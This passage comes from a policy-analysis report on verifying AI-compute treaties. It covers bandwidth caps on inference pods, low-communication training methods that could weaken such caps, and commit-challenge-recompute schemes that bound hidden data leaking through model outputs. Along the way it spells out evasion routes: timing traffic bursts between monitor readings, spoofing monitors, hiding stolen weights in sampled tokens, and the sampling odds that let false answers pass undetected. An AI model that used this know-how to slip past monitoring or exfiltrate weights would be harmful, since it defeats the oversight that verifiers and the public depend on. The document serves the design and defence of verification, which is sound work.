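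From these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alarm thresholds, one megabyte a second and two gigabytes an hour. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, but the chips finished exchanging a batch of gradients in milliseconds, so a cheater could evade the first threshold by timing the bursts to fall between readings. The hourly threshold would still catch this, because it depends on the total. Two gigabytes an hour is about 560 kilobytes a second, so the hourly threshold is the stricter one over any long period. It may be too strict, since a server that generated pictures all day at the measured peak would send 2.5 gigabytes an hour and set off the alarm. A throttle would avoid the sampling problem altogether.

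The experiment supports the premise that training and inference produce very different traffic, at least for models that fit on one or two chips. It gives less evidence about production systems, where one copy of a model may run across many servers. The cap would then have to apply to traffic in and out of the whole group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left out weather simulation and other non-AI uses of the chips, and the research experiments that take up much of the computing at AI companies. Some of these might need far more bandwidth than serving text.

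The monitor's designers admit that it was trivial to spoof, and they think an average developer, let alone a state, could hide a violation without much effort. The monitor also covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, not the separate network that staff use to manage the machines. But the designers estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks.

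Amodo Design, working at the same time, moved enforcement of the limit off the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that its 2026 prototype limits the bandwidth of each tray, a drawer in a rack that holds a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, so a cheater who controls the server's software would also have to defeat the card. For a large model, limiting each tray's bandwidth makes sense only if chips in different trays can still reach each other over the scale-up network.

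Hardware alone does not determine whether the verifier can trust the count. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also asks whether manufacturers could produce secure taps with enough bandwidth on a realistic timetable.

### Permitted work that needs more bandwidth

A cap that suits ordinary text traffic hinders several other things an honest operator needs to do. If the verifier grants exceptions for these, a cheater could exploit each one.

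Loading a model is the most obvious case. In the two-server experiment, it broke the limit of one megabyte a second before the first request arrived. Even at Lucid's one gigabit a second, a six-terabyte model would take more than 13 hours to load. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a separate fast channel, exempt from the limit, for loading models on an approved list. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading, unlike training, sends data in only one direction, so the verifier could temporarily lift the inward limit and keep the outward one. This would still prevent pods from sharing gradients. Without a check on the file, though, a cheater could bring in weights trained elsewhere.

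Images and video are harder to accommodate because the traffic is continuous. The lowest proposed limit assumes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, only need to output text. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen take in a steady stream of images, and a robot might need to take in video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest setting each cluster's limit to suit its work, taking into account the number of requests and the size of the output. But a verifier who can't see the contents of the traffic can't tell an image from a piece of a gradient. A cheater would train on the pods with the loosest limit, so it would help to have few of those pods.

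Another large flow comes from the key-value (KV) cache. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to process the text again before each new word. DeepSeek-R1 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 70 kilobytes for a token that takes up two bytes as text. The cache for a 10,000-token conversation is about 700 megabytes. Sending it to another pod would take nearly 12 minutes at one megabyte a second and about six seconds at Lucid's cap, if nothing else were using the link.

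Operators have good reasons to move these caches. Nvidia says that agents increasingly need them to persist between steps of a task, and that the network must now carry them without slowing inference. Under a cap, an operator could keep each cache inside its pod, but this wouldn't work with Lucid's random router, which will probably send the next message in a conversation to a different pod. That pod would have to receive the whole conversation again as text and recompute the cache. Lucid allowed for the extra text when it sized the cap, so the main drawback is the added computing time. Lucid acknowledges that random routing is likely to reduce performance, especially under heavy load, and that the size of the effect needs more research.

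Agents also call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and these may fetch large files. Lucid Computing would move all such tools outside the pod. The model would send a short search request as part of its normal output, using almost no bandwidth. Software elsewhere would run the search and return the result through the router as a new prompt, so the pod would never connect to the internet itself. Lucid calls this the most burdensome part of its design for AI developers, although it expects that most text services would need only modest changes. Engineers could no longer debug programs interactively inside a pod, install software there as needed or connect it directly to a store of data. Nvidia, by contrast, is building for higher bandwidth, and a single server with a link of several terabits a second would have thousands of times the bandwidth that Lucid allows for a whole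 rack.

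## How far low-communication training weakens a cap

A bandwidth cap works only if frontier training has to move enormous amounts of data between pods. Almost all large training runs do this, but only because of current training methods, which are changing. In low-communication training, groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Since 2023 this has cut the traffic between groups by a factor of hundreds and then of thousands, at least for models well below the frontier. Researchers developed these methods mostly to train one model across several data centres or to pool chips over the internet, not to evade limits, and they will probably keep pursuing those goals even under a treaty.

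### Fewer exchanges

Giving each copy of the model more text per step would let a developer exchange data less often, but the benefit is limited. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that it would cut communication less than tenfold, because a strong model needs at least thousands of sequential steps, and beyond a certain point more text per step hardly reduces that number.

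DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets each copy train alone for a while instead. The idea grew out of federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One round of DiLoCo works like this:

1. Each of M groups of chips starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps, often 100 to 500, and exchanges nothing with the others.
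3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, Δ, is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients, (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M, and treat the average as if it were a single gradient. They use it to update the shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and begin again.

Each exchange is as large as one in ordinary training but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Between exchanges, the copies drift apart. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), a larger H makes the final model worse, because the average of widely separated copies is a poorer approximation of the model that closely synchronised training would have produced.

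DiLoCo sends each outer gradient all at once, so it still occasionally needs a fast link. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) addressed this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging one at a time. Their chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, and each number in the update takes four bits instead of the usual 32. In their simulations, the chips could spend 95% of their time computing with links of one to five gigabits a second, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. Lucid Computing proposes a cap of one gigabit a second for a pod. The real training runs were much smaller than the simulated ones, with at most four billion weights and two groups of chips.

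The simulations also suggest that larger models can need less bandwidth, because the computation per step grows faster than the size of the update. A verifier therefore can't assume that a model's size will make it impractical to train with DiLoCo under a bandwidth cap.

Google has kept developing the method. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group run at its own pace and send fragments to a central synchroniser, which doesn't wait for groups that have broken down. They were mainly concerned with hardware failure, but the method still needs about a hundred times less bandwidth than ordinary training. A model with five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in eight groups, averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Quality held up in models of up to nine billion weights, the largest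 they tried. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) doesn't require all the copies to agree exactly after each exchange, so chips spend less time idle, and it reports results comparable or very close to DiLoCo's.

### Smaller updates, and the largest run so far

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's rare exchanges with much heavier compression. It divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes two bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

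4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits before compression

64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits after compression

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Each group stores what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's outer gradient, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested SparseLoCo with eight groups of chips on models of 178 million to two billion weights, and compared it with DiLoCo and ordinary training.

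In the largest test, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system scored the contributions and selected up to 20 for each round. Participants took 30 steps between exchanges. With the 146-fold compression, this cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with exchanging full 32-bit gradients at every step, or about 2,200-fold compared with the 16-bit gradients assumed in earlier sections. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 allowance for a 10,000-fold reduction now looks sensibly cautious.

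The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a set of exam questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Trained over | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
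| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2, a model from 2023, after about half as much training text. This is impressive for a run over the internet, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the two models used different data and training recipes. Nobody has trained the same 72-billion-weight model on the same text in an ordinary cluster, so how much the compression reduces quality at this size remains unknown. The run was also small by current standards. At the usual six operations per weight per token, it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the frontier run that Lucid uses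 as a reference.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, under limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are not quite consistent, because a compressed update for 72 billion weights is about two gigabytes, which would take well over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. The limits may have applied to each chip rather than to each participant. A verifier can more safely rely on the size of the update than on the reported time.

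### DiLoCo on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo as a way to get around the cap. They trained the eight-billion-weight Llama model across their two servers, once in the ordinary way and once with an exchange only every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Ordinary training sent a steady two gigabytes a second, while DiLoCo sent bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second with no traffic in between.

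The bursts exceeded the alarm threshold of one megabyte a second and were easy to tell from text inference, which averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Spreading the traffic out would not have hidden it either. At two gigabytes a second, the ordinary run must have lasted about an hour and a half. If the DiLoCo run took no longer, it averaged at least 20 megabytes a second, more than 30 times the hourly threshold. Under a hard limit of one megabyte a second, the exchanges alone would have taken more than a day.

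This is good evidence that a cap hinders plain DiLoCo, but weaker evidence about later methods. A hundred gigabytes is only a few exchanges for a model of this size. With compression like SparseLoCo's, the same exchanges might total about a gigabyte, which would not have crossed the hourly threshold. But a frontier model has perhaps a hundred times as many weights or more, and its updates are proportionally larger. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could manage with much less traffic than theirs.

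### A trillion weights under a cap

Covenant-72B's figures allow a rough estimate for a larger model. Suppose that each rack trains its own copy of a model with a trillion weights, takes ten seconds per step, and may send 10 megabytes a second:

1 trillion weights × 4 bytes ÷ 146 ≈ 27 gigabytes per update

27 gigabytes ÷ 10 megabytes a second ≈ 46 minutes of sending

30 steps × 10 seconds = 5 minutes of computing

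A rack would spend nearly 50 minutes sending data for every five minutes of computing, so training would take about ten times as long. Sending full gradients at every step would slow the same rack by a factor of tens of thousands.

The ten-second step is a guess. Covenant-72B's steps took 40 seconds, which would give 20 minutes of computing per round. The next table shows how much the step length matters under four limits like those in proposals. Each limit applies to a whole rack, and the rack's chips wait for each exchange to finish.

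| Limit per rack, per second | Time to send one update | Slowdown with 10-second steps | Slowdown with 40-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 3 days | 900 | 230 |
| 1 megabyte | 8 hours | 90 | 24 |
| 10 megabytes | 46 minutes | 10 | 3.3 |
| 125 megabytes | 4 minutes | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The real slowdown could be much greater than the table shows, because the estimate includes only the data a rack sends. Covenant-72B's participants also downloaded one another's updates. With 20 racks, each would have to download 19 updates per round. At 10 megabytes a second, that would take over 14 hours and make the slowdown about 170. A central synchroniser like the one in Decoupled DiLoCo could combine the updates before the racks download them, but the combined update would be larger than any single one because each rack sends a different set of numbers.

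A frontier run would also need far more than 20 racks. Lucid's reference run uses about 440 for three months. Nobody has published a SparseLoCo run with hundreds of copies, and adding copies is much like adding text to each step, which eventually stops saving time. Compression this heavy might also damage a trillion-weight model in ways that don't show up at 72 billion weights.

But the slowdown could also be smaller. Covenant-72B took 30 steps between exchanges, which is few by DiLoCo's standards, and INTELLECT-1 took 100, with some loss of quality. A developer willing to accept a slightly worse model could exchange data less often and train faster. Better compression would also reduce the slowdown, and 146-fold is only the best figure from a large run so far. A tenfold slowdown is therefore a rough central guess, and with a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a verifier shouldn't count on the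 hundredfold or thousandfold delay that advocates of caps usually assume.

### Making the model too big for one pod

All the methods so far assume that each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model. Lucid Computing builds its reply to DiLoCo on this assumption. Training a 60-trillion-weight model, ten times the permitted size, would take so much memory that one copy would have to span at least 16 pods.

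Each of those pods would hold one stage of the model, meaning a block of consecutive layers. DiLoCo does nothing to reduce the traffic between stages, which every token causes in both the forward and the backward pass, and the random router delivers most of it to pods that hold the wrong stage. Lucid estimates the combined effect with this formula:

I ≥ τ₀ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Lucid's value |
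|---|---|---|
| I | How many times more chip-hours the training run needs under the design than without it | The result |
| τ₀ | Tokens a second that one pod could train on without any limits | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages in the model | 16 |
| b | Bytes that cross from one stage to the next, per token | About 32 kilobytes |
| f | Share of the pods that hold the stage a message needs | 1/16 |
| β | Cap on each pod's traffic, in bytes a second | 125 million |

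A model with S stages has S − 1 boundaries between them. Each token crosses every boundary twice, once in each pass, which gives 2(S − 1) crossings of b bytes. Only a share f of the messages reach a useful pod, and the rest still use up the incoming capacity of whichever pods receive them, so each token costs 2(S − 1) · b / f bytes of capacity. Dividing this by β gives the seconds of one pod's capacity that each token takes up. Multiplying by τ₀ gives the number of tokens the pod could otherwise have trained on in that time. With Lucid's values:

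12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500

If the cheater could compress the intermediate results fourfold without harming the model, the factor would fall to about 370. At that rate, 10,000 pods with 720,000 chips in total would need about four years for a run that 440 unrestricted pods could finish in three months.

The result depends heavily on f. If the operator chooses which pods share a router, it can arrange for every message to reach a useful pod, which raises f to 1. The factor then drops to about 94, or towards 25 with the same fourfold compression. At 25, the 10,000 pods would finish in a little over three months. The higher estimates therefore depend on the audited reshuffling of pods that Lucid proposes.

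The model's size matters almost as much. Lucid warns that the routing penalty would shrink for a model only twice the permitted size. If such a model kept the same proportions and b, it would need four stages, and the formula would give a slowdown of about 300 times, or 75 times with compression. A model that fits in one pod has a single stage, so 2(S − 1) is zero and the formula gives no slowdown.

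Lucid sells verification technology and has an interest in the design. This estimate, too, came from an AI research tool and is untested, although Lucid plans to build a prototype for a hostile team to attack. Several of the calculation's assumptions favour the cheater, for example that chips never break down or wait for each other. But it covers only the methods that Lucid thought of. Lucid names new algorithms as a remaining risk, including ways to build a large model out of many pod-sized ones, though it knows of no published method of that kind that matches ordinary frontier training.

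### Models that fit inside one pod

A pod that can serve a six-trillion-weight model can train a fairly large one. One example is Marin 535B-A23B, an open model with 535 billion weights. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes how it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the plan was to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, on 11 racks of the same type as Lucid's example pod, over about three months. One such rack could do the same work in a little under three years. By Lucid's estimate of eight bytes per weight, the model would take up less than a third of the pod's fast memory. Only the training text would have to enter the pod, at an average of less than half a megabyte a second if each token takes two bytes.

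Several pods could also train one such model together, using DiLoCo or SparseLoCo. Lucid Computing leaves models of this size outside its threat model but says that the router and cap would still prevent pods from combining efficiently to train them. That claim seems too strong. DiLoCo needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary training, so Lucid's pod could hold a copy of roughly 2.3 trillion weights. With SparseLoCo's compression, an update for a model that size would take eight or nine minutes to send at 125 megabytes a second. The random router would do little to prevent this, since every pod would need the same combined update. Lucid's design therefore protects best against models much larger than the permitted one, and restraining smaller models would require a tighter cap.

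Small models also matter for research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer might keep improving its algorithms by training thousands of small models, one on each rack, and sending only the results through the cap. Its example is a model the size of GPT-3 on every rack every few hours. If this means repeating GPT-3's full training, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations, it is too optimistic, since even Lucid's example pod would need around 12 days. But shorter experiments would fit easily, and no limit on traffic could stop them, because their results are a few numbers.

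### Reinforcement learning

A cap constrains reinforcement learning less than it constrains pretraining. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is ordinary inference and produces text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that monitored pods could therefore generate the attempts while a much smaller number of chips outside the verifier's view did the training. It also cites evidence that a developer can discard most attempts and train the model almost as well on the most informative ones. On this view, the limits proposed so far would hardly slow AI development.

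The pods still need regular copies of the improved model, and a cap can slow these transfers. Sending a trillion weights at one byte each would take a little over two hours at Lucid's cap, 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Developers currently refresh the model every few minutes, although according to the same post, a delay of a few hours would probably do little harm. An update to a small part of the model would arrive much sooner. Frequent memory wipes would make these transfers harder to complete.

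Verifiers have to limit incoming traffic as well as outgoing traffic, because the heaviest transfers in reinforcement learning go into the pods, and a tighter outgoing cap alone would do almost nothing to restrict them. Images and video for permitted work also enter the pods, so operators will press for a generous incoming limit.

How much this matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model after pretraining, and evidently it can improve one a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

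A bandwidth cap that blocked only pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and to spend the time looking for better training methods. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic had the same concern about another kind of limit on pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies hold back when their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, reaches agreed levels. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

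### How long a bound might last

The traffic that training needs has fallen quickly. INTELLECT-1, described in a report of December 2024, reduced communication about 400-fold compared with full gradients at every step. Covenant-72B reached about 4,400-fold in March 2026, with a model seven times as large. That is an elevenfold improvement in 15 months, or about sevenfold a year. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, but they allow a rough calculation. If a cap slows the best known method by a factor of F, and new methods reduce the necessary traffic by a factor of r each year, the slowdown disappears after this many years:

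log F / log r

With r = 7, a thousandfold slowdown would last about three and a half years, and a tenfold slowdown would last a little over one year. Making a cap ten times tighter would always add the same amount of time, about 14 months at this rate.

General progress in training could shorten the time further, even without better communication. If a new method reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a run slowed tenfold would finish on its original schedule. There are signs that such progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

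Better algorithms aren't the only possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. On this account, the sudden drop came from OpenAI catching up, partly through larger training runs. A cap would hinder those runs but do little to stop somebody from finding a better algorithm. The loss figures can't be used to separate the two effects or to work out how much the chips had to communicate. They are a reason to review a bound often, but they don't measure how fast it will weaken.

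AI systems may also speed up the search for new methods. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around its strictest set of measures, unless AI is already doing research very quickly. It sees no fundamental reason for training to need more communication than inference. In principle, an update needn't contain more information than the text that produced it, which can be about a million times smaller than the gradient. No known method comes close to this.

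The parties could tighten the cap as low-communication training methods improve, but only until it interfered with inference. The lowest proposed limit is only about five times Google's estimated average text traffic per rack.

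## Bounding the information that declared work does not explain

Under a bandwidth cap, a verifier has to treat every permitted byte as a possible leak, because a device that only counts bytes can't distinguish answers to customers' questions from pieces of a stolen model disguised as answers. Disguising data this way is called steganography.

Yet anyone who knew what the facility was supposed to be doing could predict most of those bytes. Much of the traffic is formatting. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a service that streams its answers to customers wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, a hundred times the size of the token. This formatting counts toward a bandwidth cap, but it hardly varies, so it can hide little information. Someone who can rerun the model that produced the tokens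 can predict them too. A leakage bound counts only the information that can't be predicted in this way.

### Measuring what is left over

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then draws the next token at random using those probabilities. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same value, called the seed. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the draw.

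Unexplained information is what remains uncertain about an output once the declared computation and its inputs are known. For an answer of n tokens, it is:

U = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the declared computation assigns to the first token the facility sent, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. The result is in bits. A token that was certain adds nothing, a token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten.

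The table applies the formula to an invented answer of five tokens.

| Token sent | Probability, given the model and prompt | Bits | Probability, given the seed as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ferry | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| leaves | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| noon | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | | 1 |

At two bytes per token, the answer takes up 80 bits, and a bandwidth cap alone treats all of them as a possible leak. A verifier who knows the model and the prompt can reduce the possible leak to nine bits, and one who also knows the seed can reduce it to one. The last bit remains because a tiny difference in rounding at the third token could have made software running as declared output "departs" instead.

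U limits how much a cheater can hide. Suppose the verifier accepts only answers with at most U bits of unexplained information. Each of these has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵁ under the declared computation. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so there are at most 2ᵁ acceptable answers, and a cheater who picks one of them conveys at most U bits, however they encode the message.

### Commit, challenge, recompute

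*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a verification system based on this idea. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The system works like this:

1. The prover isolates its computing nodes so that all their traffic passes through an interlock, a gateway that works for the verifier.
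2. The interlock records a commitment to the encrypted traffic. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it.
3. From time to time, the verifier picks a recorded output at random and challenges the prover to explain it.
4. The prover shows that a computation allowed by the agreement, run on the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.
5. The better the prediction, the less room the output had for the results of undeclared work. This gives the verifier its bound.

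The prover has to make its commitment before the verifier issues the challenge. Otherwise the prover could learn which output the verifier would pick, produce that one honestly and hide data in the others, or it could rewrite its records afterwards to invent an innocent explanation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design in which the verifier holds only signed fingerprints and the prover keeps the readable data inside its own facility. This protects confidentiality but requires a lot of storage. If every token left in its own 200-byte wrapper and the prover stored it all, one fully loaded pod would fill about 12 terabytes a day.

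The interlock has to record inputs as well as outputs. Otherwise, the prover could send out part of a secret file and claim that a customer had asked the model to repeat that text. The claimed request would fully explain the output, even though no customer had made it.

Step 4 is sensitive because it requires running the prover's model on customers' data. The workshop paper proposes three ways to keep both confidential. The prover can do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the result is correct and reveals nothing else. The system is still only a design, with a prototype planned.

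### Randomness that honest inference leaves behind

The verifier cannot reject every mismatch, because rounding often makes honest reruns of the same prompt and seed give different answers. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

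A chip adds up thousands of such numbers to produce each value in a model. The order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the software version, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). The batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand. In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can also send a token to a different part of the network. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

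However, the differences are rarer than this suggests, because one changed token changes everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid that problem by feeding the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and checking, at each token, what the copy would have written next given the recorded tokens before it. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. The check also takes less computing time than generating the answer, because a model can read a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

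Their test measures how far each token was from winning the draw. In the most common sampling method, the model gives each candidate token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The seed lets the verifier reproduce the random numbers and calculate:

gap = highest total − total of the token actually sent

A gap of zero is a match, and a small gap may be due to rounding. A large gap means the token almost certainly didn't come from the declared computation. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

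The comparison depends on which machines' results count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that small changes to the sampling settings of a 30-billion-weight model became harder to detect when they accepted results from two types of Nvidia chip rather than one. The agreement therefore needs to specify the permitted chips and software fairly narrowly, since each extra variety makes cheating easier to hide.

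Several of the same researchers also measured how much hidden information a check like this would let through. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would have accepted and took the base-2 logarithm of that count as the most bits a cheater could convey there. The result is an upper limit for any method of hiding data in the tokens, because they didn't simulate a particular one. For the 30-billion-weight model, the limit was below 0.5% of what the tokens could carry without a check, so stealing the weights through the model's answers would take more than 200 times as long. The check wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens.

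At a bound of 0.5%, the 1.4 megabytes a second that a busy pod sends would hide about seven kilobytes a second. A terabyte of weights would take nearly four and a half years to leave, instead of eight days at the pod's full rate. The bound also restricts training far more tightly than any practical bandwidth cap. A compressed update for a trillion-weight model, about 27 gigabytes, takes 46 minutes to send under a cap of 10 megabytes a second, and would take about 44 days through the hidden channel.

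But 440 such pods, the number in Lucid Computing's reference training run, could together leak a terabyte in under four days. The ceiling also rests on tests with ordinary prompts and standard word-by-word generation, and unusual prompts might produce more close calls. The experiment assumed that a company was defending itself against a compromised server, with trustworthy logs, a trustworthy checking machine and seeds the attacker couldn't choose. A treaty verifier can't assume any of this when the prover owns the building.

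A bound of 0.5% may also be too loose to restrain reinforcement learning, because hidden chips might need only a small share of the attempts that monitored pods generate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says existing prototypes are too loose for this reason and includes a limit below 0.01% among its more aggressive measures.

### Making inference repeat exactly

Reaching 0.01% probably requires removing the randomness instead of measuring it, and much of the randomness seems avoidable. The researchers who reported the 0.5% result sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, and its answers branched at about 5% of points. When they ran a smaller model on their own machines, where they controlled the load, its answers branched at 0.2% of points.

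Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, went further and showed that standard inference software on Nvidia chips usually repeats itself to the last bit if the conditions are the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results. The only true randomness was in certain routines for weights stored as integers, which let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they happened to finish. Otherwise, a verifier can reproduce an output exactly from a record of:

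- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format in use
- how the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The number of other requests in the batch affects the rounding, but their content does not, so the verifier can check one answer without having those requests.

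Cankaya also built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It matched all 71 million intermediate values compared in the more complicated of the two main parts of a small model's layers. A verifier might therefore be able to check exact results without owning the prover's type of chip. So far, the program doesn't cover the mixture-of-experts designs that most frontier models use, though Cankaya expects it could.

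Exact rounding can also help expose hidden work. If a cheater adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, which often alters the rounding of the declared answers. The signal is weaker for long texts, and batch size stopped making any difference when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

Another approach is to change the software so that batch size doesn't affect the results. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results on separate H100 machines, even when the batch size varied by 20%, with a slowdown of under 2%. None of its results matched between an A100 and an H100. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids that problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, and reports identical output on different kinds of hardware. Either method makes a prover's answers easier to check but removes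 the trace that an extra request would leave in the rounding.

### How much slips past a random check

Recomputing everything would require a second data centre, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose that it checks each answer with probability s, and that a cheater replaces some answers entirely with hidden data. The chance that n false answers all escape is:

(1 − s)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ˢⁿ

On average, about 1/s false answers get through before the verifier catches one. If each holds B bytes, the cheater can expect to send:

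V ≈ B / s

A cautious cheater would stop well before this, since the chance of sending the full amount undetected is only about 37%, and the chance of sending three times as much undetected is 5%.

The next table assumes answers of 600 tokens, or 1.2 kilobytes.

| Share of answers checked | False answers before one is caught, on average | Hidden data sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 megabytes |
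| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1.2 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.2 terabytes |

Checking one answer in a million would amply protect a terabyte of weights, but if only one in a billion were checked, the whole file would have about a 43% chance of getting out undetected. Protecting a ten-kilobyte description of an algorithm would require checking a large share of all answers, because the description fits into nine of them. If the outputs were instead ten-megabyte video clips, checking one in a million would let an average of ten terabytes leave before a clip was checked. The verifier should therefore make the chance of checking an output proportional to its size, or limit how large each output can be.

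Cankaya approaches the same arithmetic from the verifier's budget. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The checks take little computation even for a big service. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, handled about two trillion tokens a day in late 2025, and a typical request had a prompt of 5,400 tokens and an answer of 600. Three server processors could recompute 3,200 of these requests in a day, counting only the raw arithmetic, but imitating the chips' rounding would multiply the work by at least ten.

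A constant chance of detection can be misleading, though, because one record in a thousand is a lot of data on a large service. OpenRouter's figures imply about 330 million requests a day, so 3,200 checks cover roughly one request in 104,000. A cheater could then expect to send about 125 megabytes before being caught, which is still far less than a frontier model's weights.

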